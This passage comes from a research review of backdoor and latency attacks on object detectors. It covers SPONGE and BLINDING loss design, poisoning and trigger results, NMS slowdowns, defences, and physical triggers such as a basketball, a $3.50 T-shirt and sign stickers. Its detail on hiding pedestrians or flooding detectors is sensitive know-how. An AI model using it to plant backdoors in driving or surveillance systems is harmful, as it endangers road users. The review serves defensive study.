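
−log(max(1 − c, ε))

where ε is a tiny positive number that prevents the logarithm of zero. The full backdoor loss, which training minimises, is

−0.6 × objectness + 0.3 × class term + 0.1 × box area

The minus sign before objectness is correct, since minimising the loss then increases objectness. The class term, however, has a plus sign. It rises from about 0.11 at c = 0.1 to about 2.30 at c = 0.9, so minimising it lowers class probabilities, which would help the confidence filter remove the false boxes. Dunnett and colleagues use a penalty of the same form in BadDet+ because it suppresses confidence.

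An earlier version of the paper has the same formula with the same sign, so the last revision didn't introduce the mistake. Subtracting the class term instead of adding it would fix the problem. The role of ε also suggests that subtraction was intended, since the term approaches the logarithm of zero only as c approaches 1, which is where SPONGE is supposed to drive it. The slowdown that Zhang and colleagues measured suggests that many boxes did pass the filter. They most likely trained the detectors as they describe in words and wrote the formula incorrectly.

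The published weights are also hard to interpret. The objectness part is a sum over all regions, while the other two parts are averages. With Faster R-CNN's roughly 21,600 reference boxes, the sum could run into the thousands, while the area penalty for a 40 × 100 box in a 448 × 448 picture is about 0.0004. Unless the code rescales the parts, the weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are almost no guide to how strongly each part acts.

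### BLINDING: nothing but background

BLINDING reverses the objectness part, so training minimizes the sum and the detector treats every region as background. Its other part makes the detector's class predictions uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues measure this uncertainty by entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose a detector with 80 classes gives "car" a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other 79 classes. The entropy is about 0.76. If every class has a probability of 1/80, or 0.0125, the entropy is 4.38, the maximum. In the YOLO example from the start, the car had a confidence of 0.8 and a class probability of 0.9, for a score of 0.72. If BLINDING lowered the confidence to 0.1 and the class probability to 0.0125, the score would be 0.00125, and the filter would remove the box.

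The paper first defines the goal differently. It takes all objects of one true class, counts how often the detector assigns each label to them, and calculates the entropy of those counts. This entropy can be high even if the detector is confident in every prediction. A detector that labelled 80 cars with 80 different classes, each with 99 per cent confidence, would reach the maximum without any box disappearing. Training can't follow the gradient of a count, so Zhang and colleagues instead use the average entropy of the individual predictions, which fits their aim better than the original definition.

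Lowering confidence by spreading probability across classes fits Faster R-CNN more naturally than YOLOv5. In Faster R-CNN, the class probabilities must sum to one, so spreading them out makes each one small. YOLOv5 scores each class independently, so several classes can have high scores at once. The paper doesn't explain how it handles this difference. On YOLOv5, the attack may have to rely more on the objectness score.

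### Reaching objects far from the patch

Both attacks compute their losses over the whole triggered image, including regions far from the patch. To lower the loss in those regions, the network has to carry information about the patch across the image, which it can do because successive layers combine information from increasingly large areas.

The attack can also fail when the patch moves from the position used in training. In DETR detectors trained with a trigger in the top left corner, Liu and colleagues found that larger triggers tolerated small shifts better. Within an 80 × 80 pixel area of that corner, the average success rate rose from 12.8 per cent for a 10-pixel trigger to 51.3 per cent for a 50-pixel one. Part of the reason is that a large patch still overlaps its original position after a small shift.

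Zhang and colleagues put one patch at a random place in every test picture, so their detectors must have learned to respond to it in many positions. But a comparison table by Liu and colleagues lists Detector Collapse as unable to work from arbitrary positions. The table also lists it as causing targeted errors, which it doesn't attempt, and as unable to generate false objects, which is the purpose of SPONGE. The original tests are better evidence, but they average results over whole pictures, so they don't show whether the attack affected objects next to the patch more than those at the far edge.

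### Results on four combinations

The experiments used YOLOv5-s, a small one-stage detector, and Faster R-CNN, each trained on MS-COCO and on PASCAL VOC. The default trigger was a chessboard an eighth as wide and an eighth as high as the picture, blended in at half strength. In a 640 by 640 pixel picture, it would measure 80 by 80 pixels.

The table shows mAP in per cent, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Each cell gives the score on clean pictures, then the score with the patch.

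| Detector and dataset | No backdoor | SPONGE | BLINDING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 37.4 / 33.2 | 35.8 / 0.4 | 36.0 / 6.6 |
| YOLOv5-s, COCO | 35.3 / 32.6 | 34.5 / 2.1 | 34.1 / 8.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 49.8 / 46.6 | 47.9 / 0.6 | 48.2 / 11.1 |
| YOLOv5-s, VOC | 52.7 / 50.3 | 50.4 / 3.6 | 50.1 / 13.5 |

The patch alone lowers a clean detector's score by 2.4 to 4.2 points, so the fair baseline for Faster R-CNN on COCO is 33.2, not 37.4. SPONGE removes nearly all of the remaining score. The paper's introduction reports a deterioration of about 99.9 per cent for Faster R-CNN on VOC, but a fall from 46.6 to 0.6 is 98.7 per cent, a difference that hardly matters in practice.

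Detectors keep more of their accuracy under BLINDING, which severely impairs them at the lenient IoU threshold of 0.5 but doesn't fully blind them. With the patch in view, YOLOv5-s still scores 28.4 on VOC, more than a third of the 77.2 it scores without a backdoor. Faster R-CNN keeps about a quarter of its score on each dataset.

On clean pictures, the backdoors lowered the detectors' scores by 0.8 to 2.6 points. A buyer with no clean copy to compare against would have trouble telling this drop from the result of an unlucky training run. Zhang and colleagues report one figure for each setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so the smaller differences between the two attacks may be due to chance.

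### What the attacks depend on

Zhang and colleagues then varied one element at a time, using YOLOv5-s on COCO. Larger patches worked better, but the share of poisoned pictures and how strongly they blended in the patch made little difference. A chessboard, a cartoon cat, a picture of a basketball and random noise worked about equally well in these digital tests. In tests with a camera, a real basketball was more reliable than any fixed pattern.

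The poisoning rate has little effect on Detector Collapse, whereas Chan and colleagues' disappearance attack became much weaker when they poisoned only 1 per cent of the pictures. This is probably because a false label has to compete with many correct ones, while Detector Collapse acts directly on every region of each triggered picture.

Objectness was the most important loss term for SPONGE. Removing the area term raised the triggered mAP from 2.1 to roughly 11, and removing the class term raised it to roughly 14, both still well below a clean detector's 32.6. The class result doesn't establish the sign of the class term, because lowering the confidence of real detections would also reduce mAP. For BLINDING, Zhang and colleagues report that both terms matter.

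The area term has a surprisingly large effect, given how small its printed value is for ordinary boxes. It may act mainly on very large boxes, or the code may scale it differently.

### An uneven contest with older attacks

Detector Collapse did far more damage on triggered images than any older backdoor in the comparison. The table gives the mAP on triggered COCO images, where a lower score means more damage.

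| Attack | Where its errors should appear | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5-s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but with the patch | – | 33.2 | 32.6 |
| Chan and colleagues, generation | At the trigger | 17.0 | 18.5 |
| Chan and colleagues, regional misclassification | On the object with the trigger | 25.8 | 19.7 |
| Chan and colleagues, global misclassification | Whole picture | 14.4 | 14.2 |
| Luo and colleagues, adapted to add false boxes | Around the trigger | 11.7 | 15.2 |
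| Luo and colleagues, disappearance | On the object with the trigger | 16.6 | 22.6 |
| Clean-label, generation | At the trigger | 29.8 | 30.0 |
| Clean-label, disappearance | On the object with the trigger | 29.3 | 30.2 |
| SPONGE | Whole picture | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| BLINDING | Whole picture | 6.6 | 8.5 |

Most of the rival attacks could not have done well in this comparison. Luo and colleagues put a patch on every object in their own tests, but here each image had only one patch, which might land on empty road. A clean-label attack succeeds if it makes a single pedestrian disappear, but that barely changes the mAP of the whole dataset. SPONGE and BLINDING are clearly stronger at damaging detection across a scene with one patch, but the comparison doesn't show which backdoor works best for hiding one pedestrian.

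Global misclassification is the closest comparison because it is the only competing attack designed to affect the whole image. But Chan and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who does not control training.

Some of the figures for the competing attacks are also puzzling. Chan and colleagues' original generation attack adds a false "person" box at the trigger. This can harm average precision only for people, one of COCO's 80 classes, so it can lower mAP by at most 1.25 points. Yet the generation attack in this comparison cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 33.2 to 17.0. Zhang and colleagues must have trained a broader version, perhaps with false boxes of many classes, or else the trigger disturbed the detector in unintended ways. They mention adapting Luo and colleagues' attack to produce many random boxes, but describe no such change to the generation attack.

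### How many objects disappeared?

Zhang and colleagues inferred from BLINDING's low mAP that the detectors missed most of the objects. That is plausible, but they didn't count the missed objects. Dunnett and colleagues later found a detector with an mAP below 5 that still detected most of the objects carrying a trigger.

The published figures suggest that part of the mAP lost under BLINDING comes from poorly placed boxes rather than missing ones. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, raising the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 reduces mAP on triggered images by about a third without a backdoor (53.8 to 35.7), but by 60 per cent under BLINDING (14.2 to 5.7). The same pattern appears in all four combinations of detector and dataset. Many of the remaining boxes therefore seem to fit their objects badly, although BLINDING has no term that acts on the position or size of a box.

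The remaining mAP may also understate how many objects BLINDING hides in use, depending on the system's confidence filter. Average precision depends on how detections rank, not on the scores themselves. If a backdoor divided every score by 100, a car detection would fall from 0.72 to 0.0072, and any driving system with a sensible confidence filter would discard it. An evaluator who kept all the boxes would still find the same mAP as before. Counting the real objects still detected at the system's normal confidence threshold would show how many the attack hides in use.

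Lu and colleagues came closer to that with AnywhereDoor, which made every object disappear almost every time. But its trigger covers the whole picture, so these results don't show that one small patch could do the same.

Other researchers have since made both attacks work. To study how to find backdoored detectors, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained their own SPONGE and BLINDING models in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, varying the trigger, its position and the poisoning rate. They used YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on the same two datasets and kept 18 models per attack for each pairing of detector and dataset, or 72 per attack. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, every model scored above 60 per cent mAP on clean pictures and below 5 per cent with the trigger. For BLINDING, the scores with the trigger are much lower than the original 14.2 to 28.4.

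Wang and colleagues discarded every model that didn't meet the two thresholds and don't report how many they discarded, so their collection shows that strong versions exist but not how easily an attacker can get one. Their detectors also can't have been exact copies of the originals, because Zhang and colleagues' clean models scored only 58.1 and 53.7 on COCO at the same IoU threshold, too low to qualify.

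## When does a flood of detections slow a detector down?

SPONGE ruins a detector's accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues also designed it to deny service by using up computing time and delaying detections. A car moving at 50 km/h travels 14 metres during a one-second delay. The delay comes mainly from NMS, whose work grows much faster than the number of boxes it receives.

### Counting comparisons

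Suppose four "car" boxes pass the confidence filter. If all four lie on the same car, NMS keeps the best one, compares it with the other three and deletes them, which takes three comparisons. If the boxes are far apart, the first round deletes nothing. NMS then compares the second box with the remaining two, and the third with the last, for a total of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. For n boxes that don't overlap, the total is

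n(n − 1)/2

so 100 boxes need 4,950 comparisons and 1,000 boxes need 499,500. Ten times as many boxes means about a hundred times as much work.

Zhang and colleagues call this growth factorial, as Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues did two years earlier in *Phantom Sponges* (2022). Shapira and colleagues correctly note that in the worst case each round removes only one box, but the comparisons from each round are added, not multiplied as in a factorial. For 20 boxes, NMS needs at most 190 comparisons. The factorial of 20 is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and that many comparisons would take 77 years at a billion per second.

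Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, analysed the NMS code that commonly runs on graphics processors (GPUs). It calculates the overlap of every pair before deleting anything, so even a pile of identical boxes is expensive. With C boxes entering NMS and B leaving it, they model the time as

s(C² + BC)

where s is a constant fitted to the measurements. If NMS deletes nearly everything, the time is about sC², and if it keeps everything, 2sC². Helping boxes escape deletion can therefore double the time at most, while adding boxes can increase it much more. When there are few boxes, fixed overheads hide the growth altogether.

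SPONGE's penalty on box area should therefore matter less for delay than its objectness term, which creates the extra boxes. Zhang and colleagues report how removing each term affected mAP, but not how it affected running time.

The simplest NMS code handles each class separately, which limits the slowdown if the false boxes are spread over many classes. A thousand boxes divided equally among ten classes need at most 49,500 comparisons, about a tenth of what they would need in a single class. Shapira and colleagues therefore made all their false boxes "cars". Another common version handles all classes in one pass, so the attacker doesn't need to choose a class.

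### From altered pictures to a trigger

Phantom Sponges and Overload alter the images a detector receives without changing the detector itself. Every attack on object detectors listed in the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) works this way.

Shapira and colleagues computed a single pattern that the attacker adds to every frame of a video. It raises the confidence of boxes that would otherwise fail the filter, and is designed to preserve the detections of real objects so that the attack goes unnoticed longer. With an ordinary picture, about 80 boxes reach NMS. On driving pictures, one version of the pattern increased this to 9,000 and kept 77 per cent of the original detections. A stronger version increased it to 19,200 but kept only 18 per cent, which shows that the two aims conflict.

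With the stronger pattern, YOLOv5 took 62.2 milliseconds (ms) per video frame instead of 24.7, and NMS accounted for nearly all the increase. The frame rate fell from about 40 per second to 16. Shapira and colleagues report a 251 per cent increase in running time, but the attacked video took about 2.5 times as long, an increase of about 150 per cent.

Chen and colleagues computed a new alteration for each picture and dropped the goal of preserving real detections. Their attack only raises confidence, giving extra weight to parts of the picture where it can still add boxes. On a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras, it raised the median time for the small version of YOLOv5 from 16.4 to 217.8 ms. About 24,000 of a possible 25,200 boxes entered NMS. The attack slowed more powerful GPUs by a factor of about three to six.

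Both attacks require detailed knowledge of the detector and must alter the pictures while it runs. Patterns computed for one YOLO version had almost no effect on other versions unless the attacker had included them in the computation. SPONGE moves this work to training, after which a patch in view is enough to slow the detector.

### SPONGE on three devices

Zhang and colleagues timed SPONGE on an ordinary processor (CPU) and two graphics cards. Each cell shows the milliseconds per triggered picture without the backdoor, then with it, then the slowdown.

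| Detector and dataset | CPU | RTX 3090 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, COCO | 99.3 → 691.2 (7.0×) | 6.3 → 137.5 (21.8×) | 5.1 → 114.3 (22.4×) |
| YOLOv5, VOC | 90.8 → 620.7 (6.8×) | 6.1 → 120.9 (19.8×) | 4.9 → 102.1 (20.8×) |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 1,937.5 → 20,410.1 (10.5×) | 94.4 → 864.2 (9.2×) | 77.0 → 753.8 (9.8×) |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 1,880.2 → 17,596.4 (9.4×) | 90.5 → 825.2 (9.1×) | 74.7 → 740.3 (9.9×) |

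The paper reports an average slowdown of 7 to 10 times, but this hides the largest slowdowns because it averages milliseconds across all three devices, and the slow CPU dominates the result. For YOLOv5 on COCO, the mean time increases by a factor of 8.5, from 36.9 to 314.3 ms, although the detector becomes about 22 times slower on both graphics cards. The average frame rate under attack in this case is 5.8 per second. The paper prints 17.4, which is the sum of the three devices' rates.

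The ratios can also be misleading. Video at 30 frames per second allows 33 ms per frame, and the CPU was already too slow for that before SPONGE added 592 ms per picture. On the RTX 3090, SPONGE adds only 131 ms, but this makes a detector that easily met the limit miss it by a wide margin.

These delays are surprisingly long compared with those from altered pictures. Overload made YOLOv5 produce nearly the maximum number of boxes, yet it added only 38 ms on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many boxes entered NMS or which settings they used. Their delays may be longer because their code let the same box enter NMS once for each plausible class, which would raise the total. Without the settings, we can't assume that the 22-times slowdown applies to other YOLOv5 setups, which may slow down much less.

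There is little other evidence on backdoors that cause delay. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes another backdoor that prolongs NMS when a trigger is present. It also cites an attack that flips 31 bits of a finished model in memory, which slowed detection by up to 20.4 times.

### Limits on the number of boxes

Limiting the number of detections helps only if the limit applies before NMS. In the popular Ultralytics code for YOLO, one setting caps the number of detections NMS returns, usually at 300, but NMS has made all its comparisons by then. Gu and colleagues point this out when discussing EVADE, a re-test of four published attacks that alter pictures. Lowering the limit from 300 to 10 left only 6 to 8 detections per attacked picture, but this does not show that NMS ran faster.

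The number of boxes a network can produce limits how many can reach NMS, and this number has fallen in newer models. For a 640 by 640 pixel image, YOLOv5 produces 25,200 candidate boxes and YOLOv8 produces 8,400. With a third as many boxes, there are about a ninth as many possible pairs, 35 million instead of 318 million.

In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters. They ran the small versions of both detectors with TensorRT, software that speeds up networks on Nvidia hardware, and attacked them with Overload. The table gives the time per picture in milliseconds.

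| Device | YOLOv5s, normal | YOLOv5s, attacked | YOLOv8s, normal | YOLOv8s, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Xavier NX | 30.8 | 418.5 | 42.2 | 45.7 |
| Jetson Orin NX | 19.2 | 87.7 | 18.2 | 21.7 |
| GTX 1650 Ti laptop | 14.1 | 64.9 | 13.8 | 16.0 |
| RTX 4070 Ti Super | 6.3 | 28.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

YOLOv8 hardly slowed down on any device. The difference is larger than expected from a ninefold reduction in comparisons, probably because 8,400 boxes are too few to outweigh the fixed overheads. Chen and colleagues' measurements with the smallest YOLOv5 on a Jetson NX fit this explanation. One attacked picture took 22.6 ms with about 12,000 boxes, while another took 128.9 ms with about 22,000. SPONGE's published delays come from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so they are a poor basis for predicting how much it would slow YOLOv8.

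Operators can also set a stricter limit, but Chen and colleagues warn that it may discard real objects in crowded scenes. Against SPONGE, a limit would restore the detector's speed but not its accuracy. The code normally keeps the highest-scoring boxes, and SPONGE's near-zero mAP suggests that few of those would be correct.

Stopping NMS after a fixed time has a similar problem, because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, interrupting detection gives the attacker the loss of service they wanted. Some code also processes pictures in batches and skips the rest of the batch once the time runs out, so one attacked picture can keep several good ones from being processed.

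### Does faster code solve the problem?

Better hardware and code shorten the delay, but they do not change how the number of comparisons grows. In the NMS code that Wang and colleagues studied, the GPU calculates the overlaps and the CPU decides which boxes to delete. The calculations took most of the time on the small Jetson devices, but on desktop cards the slowest part was moving data between the two processors, so a faster GPU alone would only partly reduce the delay. TensorRT didn't remove the delay for YOLOv5 either, although the attacked detector still met a 33 ms deadline on the RTX 4070 Ti Super.

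EVADE reached the more reassuring conclusion that attackers can't supply enough boxes to delay NMS beyond 100 ms when it runs on a GPU. On a CPU, attacks could delay YOLOv5 by up to two seconds but YOLOv8 by less than half a second. For the GPU conclusion, EVADE timed NMS on artificial boxes and compared the results with each model's box limit, rather than running every attack on every device. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' results on the Jetson NX, or with SPONGE's 137.5 ms on an RTX 3090. Differences in NMS code and settings could explain the conflict, but the original papers often omit these details.

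### Detectors without NMS and the trackers behind them

DETR and some newer YOLO versions don't use NMS, so a flood of detections can't overload it. Wang and colleagues ran DETR and its faster successor RT-DETR on pictures with up to 100 objects, and the running time barely changed.

A flood of false detections can still slow the program that receives them. Cars and surveillance systems often pass detections to a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame. The tracker predicts where each known object should be and compares these predictions with the new detections. Ten known objects and ten detections give 100 pairs to consider, while forty of each give 1,600. The tracker also keeps false objects in memory, usually for 30 frames in these tests, so the work can build up.

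In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked this step with altered pictures rather than a backdoor. They computed one fixed pattern per detector, added it to driving videos and timed the system on a Jetson AGX Orin. The table gives the slowdown of the detector and tracker together and, in brackets, the share of frames that missed a 33 ms deadline. The weak pattern changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the strong one by at most 32.

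| Detector and tracker | Weak pattern | Strong pattern |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, ByteTrack | 1.47× (0%) | 6.90× (62%) |
| YOLOv10, OC-SORT | 2.11× (0%) | 13.54× (100%) |
| YOLO26, ByteTrack | 1.18× (0%) | 3.10× (0%) |
| YOLO26, OC-SORT | 1.37× (0%) | 5.09× (72%) |
| RT-DETR, ByteTrack | 1.09× (0%) | 1.90× (26%) |
| RT-DETR, OC-SORT | 1.11× (0%) | 2.19× (78%) |

The detectors' running time changed by no more than 1 per cent, so the delay came from the trackers. With the weak pattern, the delay was too small to cause a missed deadline, and the severe failures occurred only with an alteration four times as strong. A SPONGE-like backdoor could plausibly produce the same flood without altering every frame, since its trigger is a patch in the scene, but the TrackFlood experiments did not include one.

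Gu and colleagues also tried limiting the detections that reach the tracker. For RT-DETR under the weak attack, a limit of ten cut the slowdown from 1.08 to 1.01 times, but on clean video it let through only 42 per cent of the usual detections. The small speedup did not justify losing so many detections, because the undefended system was still meeting its deadlines. They did not test the limit against the strong pattern, where the loss might be justified. Even a strict limit lets false objects accumulate over several frames, since ten new ones per frame can become about 300 in the tracker's memory.

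### Training a detector to resist the flood

Wang and colleagues' defence trains the detector to produce fewer false boxes when attacked. They alter training pictures to raise the objectness score and teach the detector to give the right answer anyway. They alter mainly the background, because latency attacks create false objects more easily on empty road or sky than on top of real objects. They also estimate how many boxes a device can handle within its deadline and train until attacked pictures produce fewer than that.

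On a Jetson Orin NX under attack, the defence raised the speed from 13 to 43 frames per second and recovered much of the lost accuracy. The table gives YOLOv5s's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with ordinary training and with the defence.

| Pictures | PASCAL VOC | COCO | Berkeley driving pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.3 → 68.9 | 51.3 → 43.6 | 50.7 → 34.6 |
| Phantom Sponges | 7.5 → 61.3 | 8.8 → 36.9 | 7.6 → 25.1 |
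| Overload | 4.5 → 53.3 | 7.9 → 36.7 | 4.7 → 26.5 |

The defense lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The loss is modest on PASCAL VOC, but on the driving pictures the detector loses about a third of its mAP, which would be hard to accept in a car that may never face such an attack.

Wang and colleagues tested the defence only against altered pictures. It would be harder to use against SPONGE, because the attacker controls the training and has no reason to include it. A buyer could apply the defence to the finished detector, but it trains the detector to resist faint changes spread across the background, while SPONGE is triggered by a distinct patch that the buyer has never seen.

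## Do these backdoors work in front of a real camera?

These backdoors can work in front of a real camera, but usually less often than tests on edited images suggest. Except for the umbrella backdoor, the results described so far come from triggers added to image files, where the attacker chooses the trigger's exact size, colours and orientation. On a street, the attacker can only put an object in view and hope the detector recognises it.

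Physical triggers are almost as old as backdoor research. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passananti et al., 2020) mentions an early demonstration in which a network trained with digital yellow squares as the trigger misread a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it. Wenger and colleagues tested seven everyday objects as triggers for image classifiers. Detectors are harder to attack because the trigger may be a tiny part of a crowded picture.

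### What a camera does to a trigger

An object's width in a picture is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera, so a trigger sticker that is 80 pixels wide at 1 metre is only 16 pixels wide at 5 metres. When Liu and colleagues tested the DETR backdoor trained with a 50-pixel trigger in one corner, its success rate fell from 87 per cent to about 70 per cent with a 100-pixel trigger, and to less than 10 per cent with a 10-pixel trigger.

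A flat pattern also looks narrower from the side, at about a quarter of its full width when the camera is at 15° to the surface. Light changes its colours and contrast, and movement blurs it. The attacker also can't choose where in the picture the trigger will appear, which is a serious problem for a backdoor trained to respond only to a trigger in one corner.

The usual remedy is to include this variation in the training pictures. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), Qian, Ji and colleagues scaled the trigger to the size of the object carrying it, because a pattern on a person's shirt looks smaller when the person is farther away. They also trained the detector on simulated physical disturbances, choosing the ones that made the trigger hardest to recognise.

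### A real basketball and four printed patterns

Zhang and colleagues tested Detector Collapse with a camera and a backdoored YOLOv5. They filmed the trigger from five angles between 15° and 165°, where 90° is straight on, and from five distances between 1 and 5 metres, recording 100 consecutive frames for each. The table shows the percentage of frames in which the backdoor worked.

| Trigger | Straight on | Most oblique angles | Average over angles | Nearest | Furthest | Average over distances |
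|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed cartoon cat | 92.9 | 14.7 | 49.7 | 52.4 | 0 | 32.9 |
| Printed chessboard | 93.1 | 16.0 | 51.6 | 54.1 | 0 | 34.7 |
| Printed basketball | 95.0 | 14.7 | 47.9 | 53.9 | 0 | 37.6 |
| Printed random noise | 88.4 | 5.2 | 26.7 | 61.3 | 0 | 27.3 |
| Real basketball | 91.5 | 59.2 | 76.3 | 53.7 | 40.5 | 75.0 |

The printed patterns worked about as well as the ball when viewed straight on, but the ball worked much better from the side and from farther away. All five triggers worked poorly at the position nearest the camera, perhaps because they filled more of the picture than the trigger had in training.

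With the printed patterns, the detector had learned one fixed image. To train it on the basketball, Zhang and colleagues used an image generator to add balls to the training pictures, each slightly different and blended into its surroundings. The detector then had to learn what basketballs have in common, which helps it recognize a real one better than memorizing exact pixels would.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from this training, because the real ball was also round. A printed basketball looks like a narrow oval when the camera sees it from the side, while a real one still looks like a ball. Testing the real ball on a detector trained with the fixed picture would have separated the effect of the training from the effect of the shape. The distance results favour the training, because being round doesn't help at a distance. At the second-furthest position, the ball worked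 in 86.7 per cent of frames, while each printed pattern worked in fewer than 5 per cent. But Zhang and colleagues don't give the sizes of the printed patterns, so the ball may have been larger.

They also don't say whether they filmed SPONGE or BLINDING, or what counted as success in a single frame. They had measured both attacks by mAP over thousands of pictures, and a drop in mAP has no obvious equivalent in one frame. Many of the published rates, such as 14.68 per cent, can't be a share of exactly 100 frames, so either the number of frames varied or the figures are averages of several runs.

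Five metres is also very close for a car, which covers that distance in 0.36 seconds at 50 km/h. A basketball is about 24 cm across, so an object 50 metres away would have to be about 2.4 metres wide to look as large to the same camera as the ball did at 5 metres.

### A mug seen from every side

DETOUR, an attack Liu and colleagues published in 2026, uses even more varied training. They photographed a mug while moving the camera around it, then pasted the photographs into training pictures at many sizes and positions. The victim's detector was DETR, and the attacker controlled its training.

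This made the backdoor much less dependent on position. With a 50-pixel mug as the trigger, the attack that turns every object into a person succeeded 82.6 per cent of the time, averaged over a grid of positions across the picture. A comparison attack, trained with the trigger only in the top left corner, succeeded 4.5 per cent of the time. When the goal was to make objects disappear, the averages were 90.6 and 16.2 per cent.

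Liu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor would work reliably in deployed systems, but they got these figures by pasting photographs of the mug into COCO pictures. This tests the effects of size, position and viewing angle, but not those of shadows, poor light, motion blur or partial obstruction. The pasted views also seem to come from the same set of photographs as the training views, which would make the angles easier than those of a newly filmed mug. DETOUR is good evidence that varied training can overcome the dependence on position, but it doesn't establish how well a real mug would work.

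### A T-shirt for $3.50

Some of the best results with a real trigger come from clothing. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025), Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues bought a blue T-shirt online for about $3.50 and trained detectors to miss the person wearing it. They prepared the poisoned training data from 552 photographs rather than pasting a digital shirt into pictures. They tested the detectors on 19 videos with about 11,800 frames, including scenes in a crowded underground cafeteria.

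When the attacker supplied the training data or ran the training, backdoors in the one-stage detectors YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet had average success rates above 98 per cent in nearly all of six general scenarios. In another test, the victim trained a backdoored CenterNet further to recognise new classes, and the backdoor still worked 78 per cent of the time on average.

Faster R-CNN was more resistant. Poisoning even 3 per cent of the training pictures did not, on its own, hide people well enough. When Ma and colleagues also changed the training loss, the average success rate rose to as much as 94 per cent with the same data. As with BadDet+, the attack on this detector worked well only when the attacker also controlled the training.

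Distance and lighting affected the results most because they determine how clearly the camera captures the shirt. Zhang and colleagues varied only distance and angle in their basketball trial, so they did not test the effect of lighting.

The umbrella backdoor has a longer range than these triggers. Zhao and colleagues filmed a person under an umbrella with a phone from 1 to 17 metres away, and the attack worked in at least 96 per cent of the frames with both YOLO versions. They put the limit of earlier T-shirt attacks at 10 metres. Their results changed little between footage shot indoors, against backlight in a corridor, in outdoor shade and in strong sunlight. The relative position of two boxes doesn't depend on fine patterns or exact colours, so the trigger still works in bad light as long as the detector can make out both objects. Huo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom*, also use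 interactions between objects as a trigger and report that their attack works in physical environments.

Like umbrellas, T-shirts can set off a backdoor by accident. Ma and colleagues checked for this by filming people in shirts of the same style but different colours. They found that Qian and colleagues' earlier work on a T-shirt trigger lacked this test. They also point out that an attacker could choose a company uniform as the trigger, so that a self-driving car would overlook everyone wearing it. Employees would then trigger the backdoor without knowing about it.

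### Traffic signs filmed from a moving car

In most of these trials, the camera was still or the distances were short. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, came closer to real driving. They filmed roadside signs from 10 to 60 metres away with a phone on the dashboard of a car travelling at 30 to 80 km/h, and filmed cars from a drone flying 20 metres above them. Their triggers were sticky notes, a flower sticker and two other patterns. They released 44 videos with more than 32,000 frames.

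Doan and colleagues found that poisoning training pictures with digital triggers was not effective against detectors in the real world, although it does create working physical backdoors in image classifiers. Their own method, called Morphing or Morph, was effective. It fills empty parts of the training pictures with extra objects that carry images of the physical trigger, so the detector trains on more examples, and more realistic ones. In their demonstrations, a trigger made the detector misclassify give-way signs and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs. The method needs a separate collection of such objects and training scenes with enough empty space to hold them.

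Dunnett and colleagues tested BadDet+ on the traffic-sign videos. They trained detectors on images with digital blue squares, then tested them on filmed signs with real blue notes. The table shows the percentage of signs that disappeared from the detectors' output, first with digital triggers and then with physical ones.

| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDet+ | 93.8 → 59.6 | 94.9 → 62.0 | 97.8 → 85.2 | 93.0 → 65.6 |
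| Morph, adapted | 13.2 → 15.2 | 12.9 → 7.7 | 64.3 → 54.9 | 54.4 → 50.7 |
| Luo and colleagues | 61.9 → 15.4 | 4.0 → 0.5 | 28.0 → 27.1 | 65.3 → 38.1 |
| The same, boxes deleted | 59.0 → 14.5 | 4.2 → 0.5 | 94.4 → 70.3 | 65.1 → 35.5 |

BadDet+ lost about a third of its effect on three of the four detectors, but it still hid most of the signs. Faster R-CNN missed 62.0 per cent of the filmed signs. Ordinary misses can't explain that figure, because the same type of detector missed only 0.5 per cent with Luo and colleagues' backdoor, which hardly worked.

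That 0.5 per cent is weak evidence that the attack fails to carry over from digital pictures to real signs, because it had already failed on the digital ones. The results for FCOS are better evidence of a gap, since the same attack fell from 61.9 per cent on digital pictures to 15.4 per cent on real signs. Luo and colleagues had reported that their backdoor was effective in physical settings, but these tests suggest that its effectiveness there depends heavily on the detector.

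Digital poisoning did work in one case. Deleting the bounding boxes of objects with a digital trigger made 70.3 per cent of the real signs disappear from DINO's output, and the attacker does not need to control the training process.

Morph's results changed little between digital and physical signs, as its design would suggest, but they were often low even on digital signs. Dunnett and colleagues had adapted Morph to hide objects of any class, so the original may work better than these results suggest.

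For misclassification, the researchers again checked whether the detector still reported the sign's true class. With BadDet+ on Faster R-CNN, the detector reported the false class on 97.8 per cent of digital signs and 89.8 per cent of physical ones, and still reported the true class on 4.1 and 26.8 per cent respectively. With the older BadDet attack, it reported the false class on 94.1 per cent of physical signs but still reported the true class on 99.0 per cent of them.

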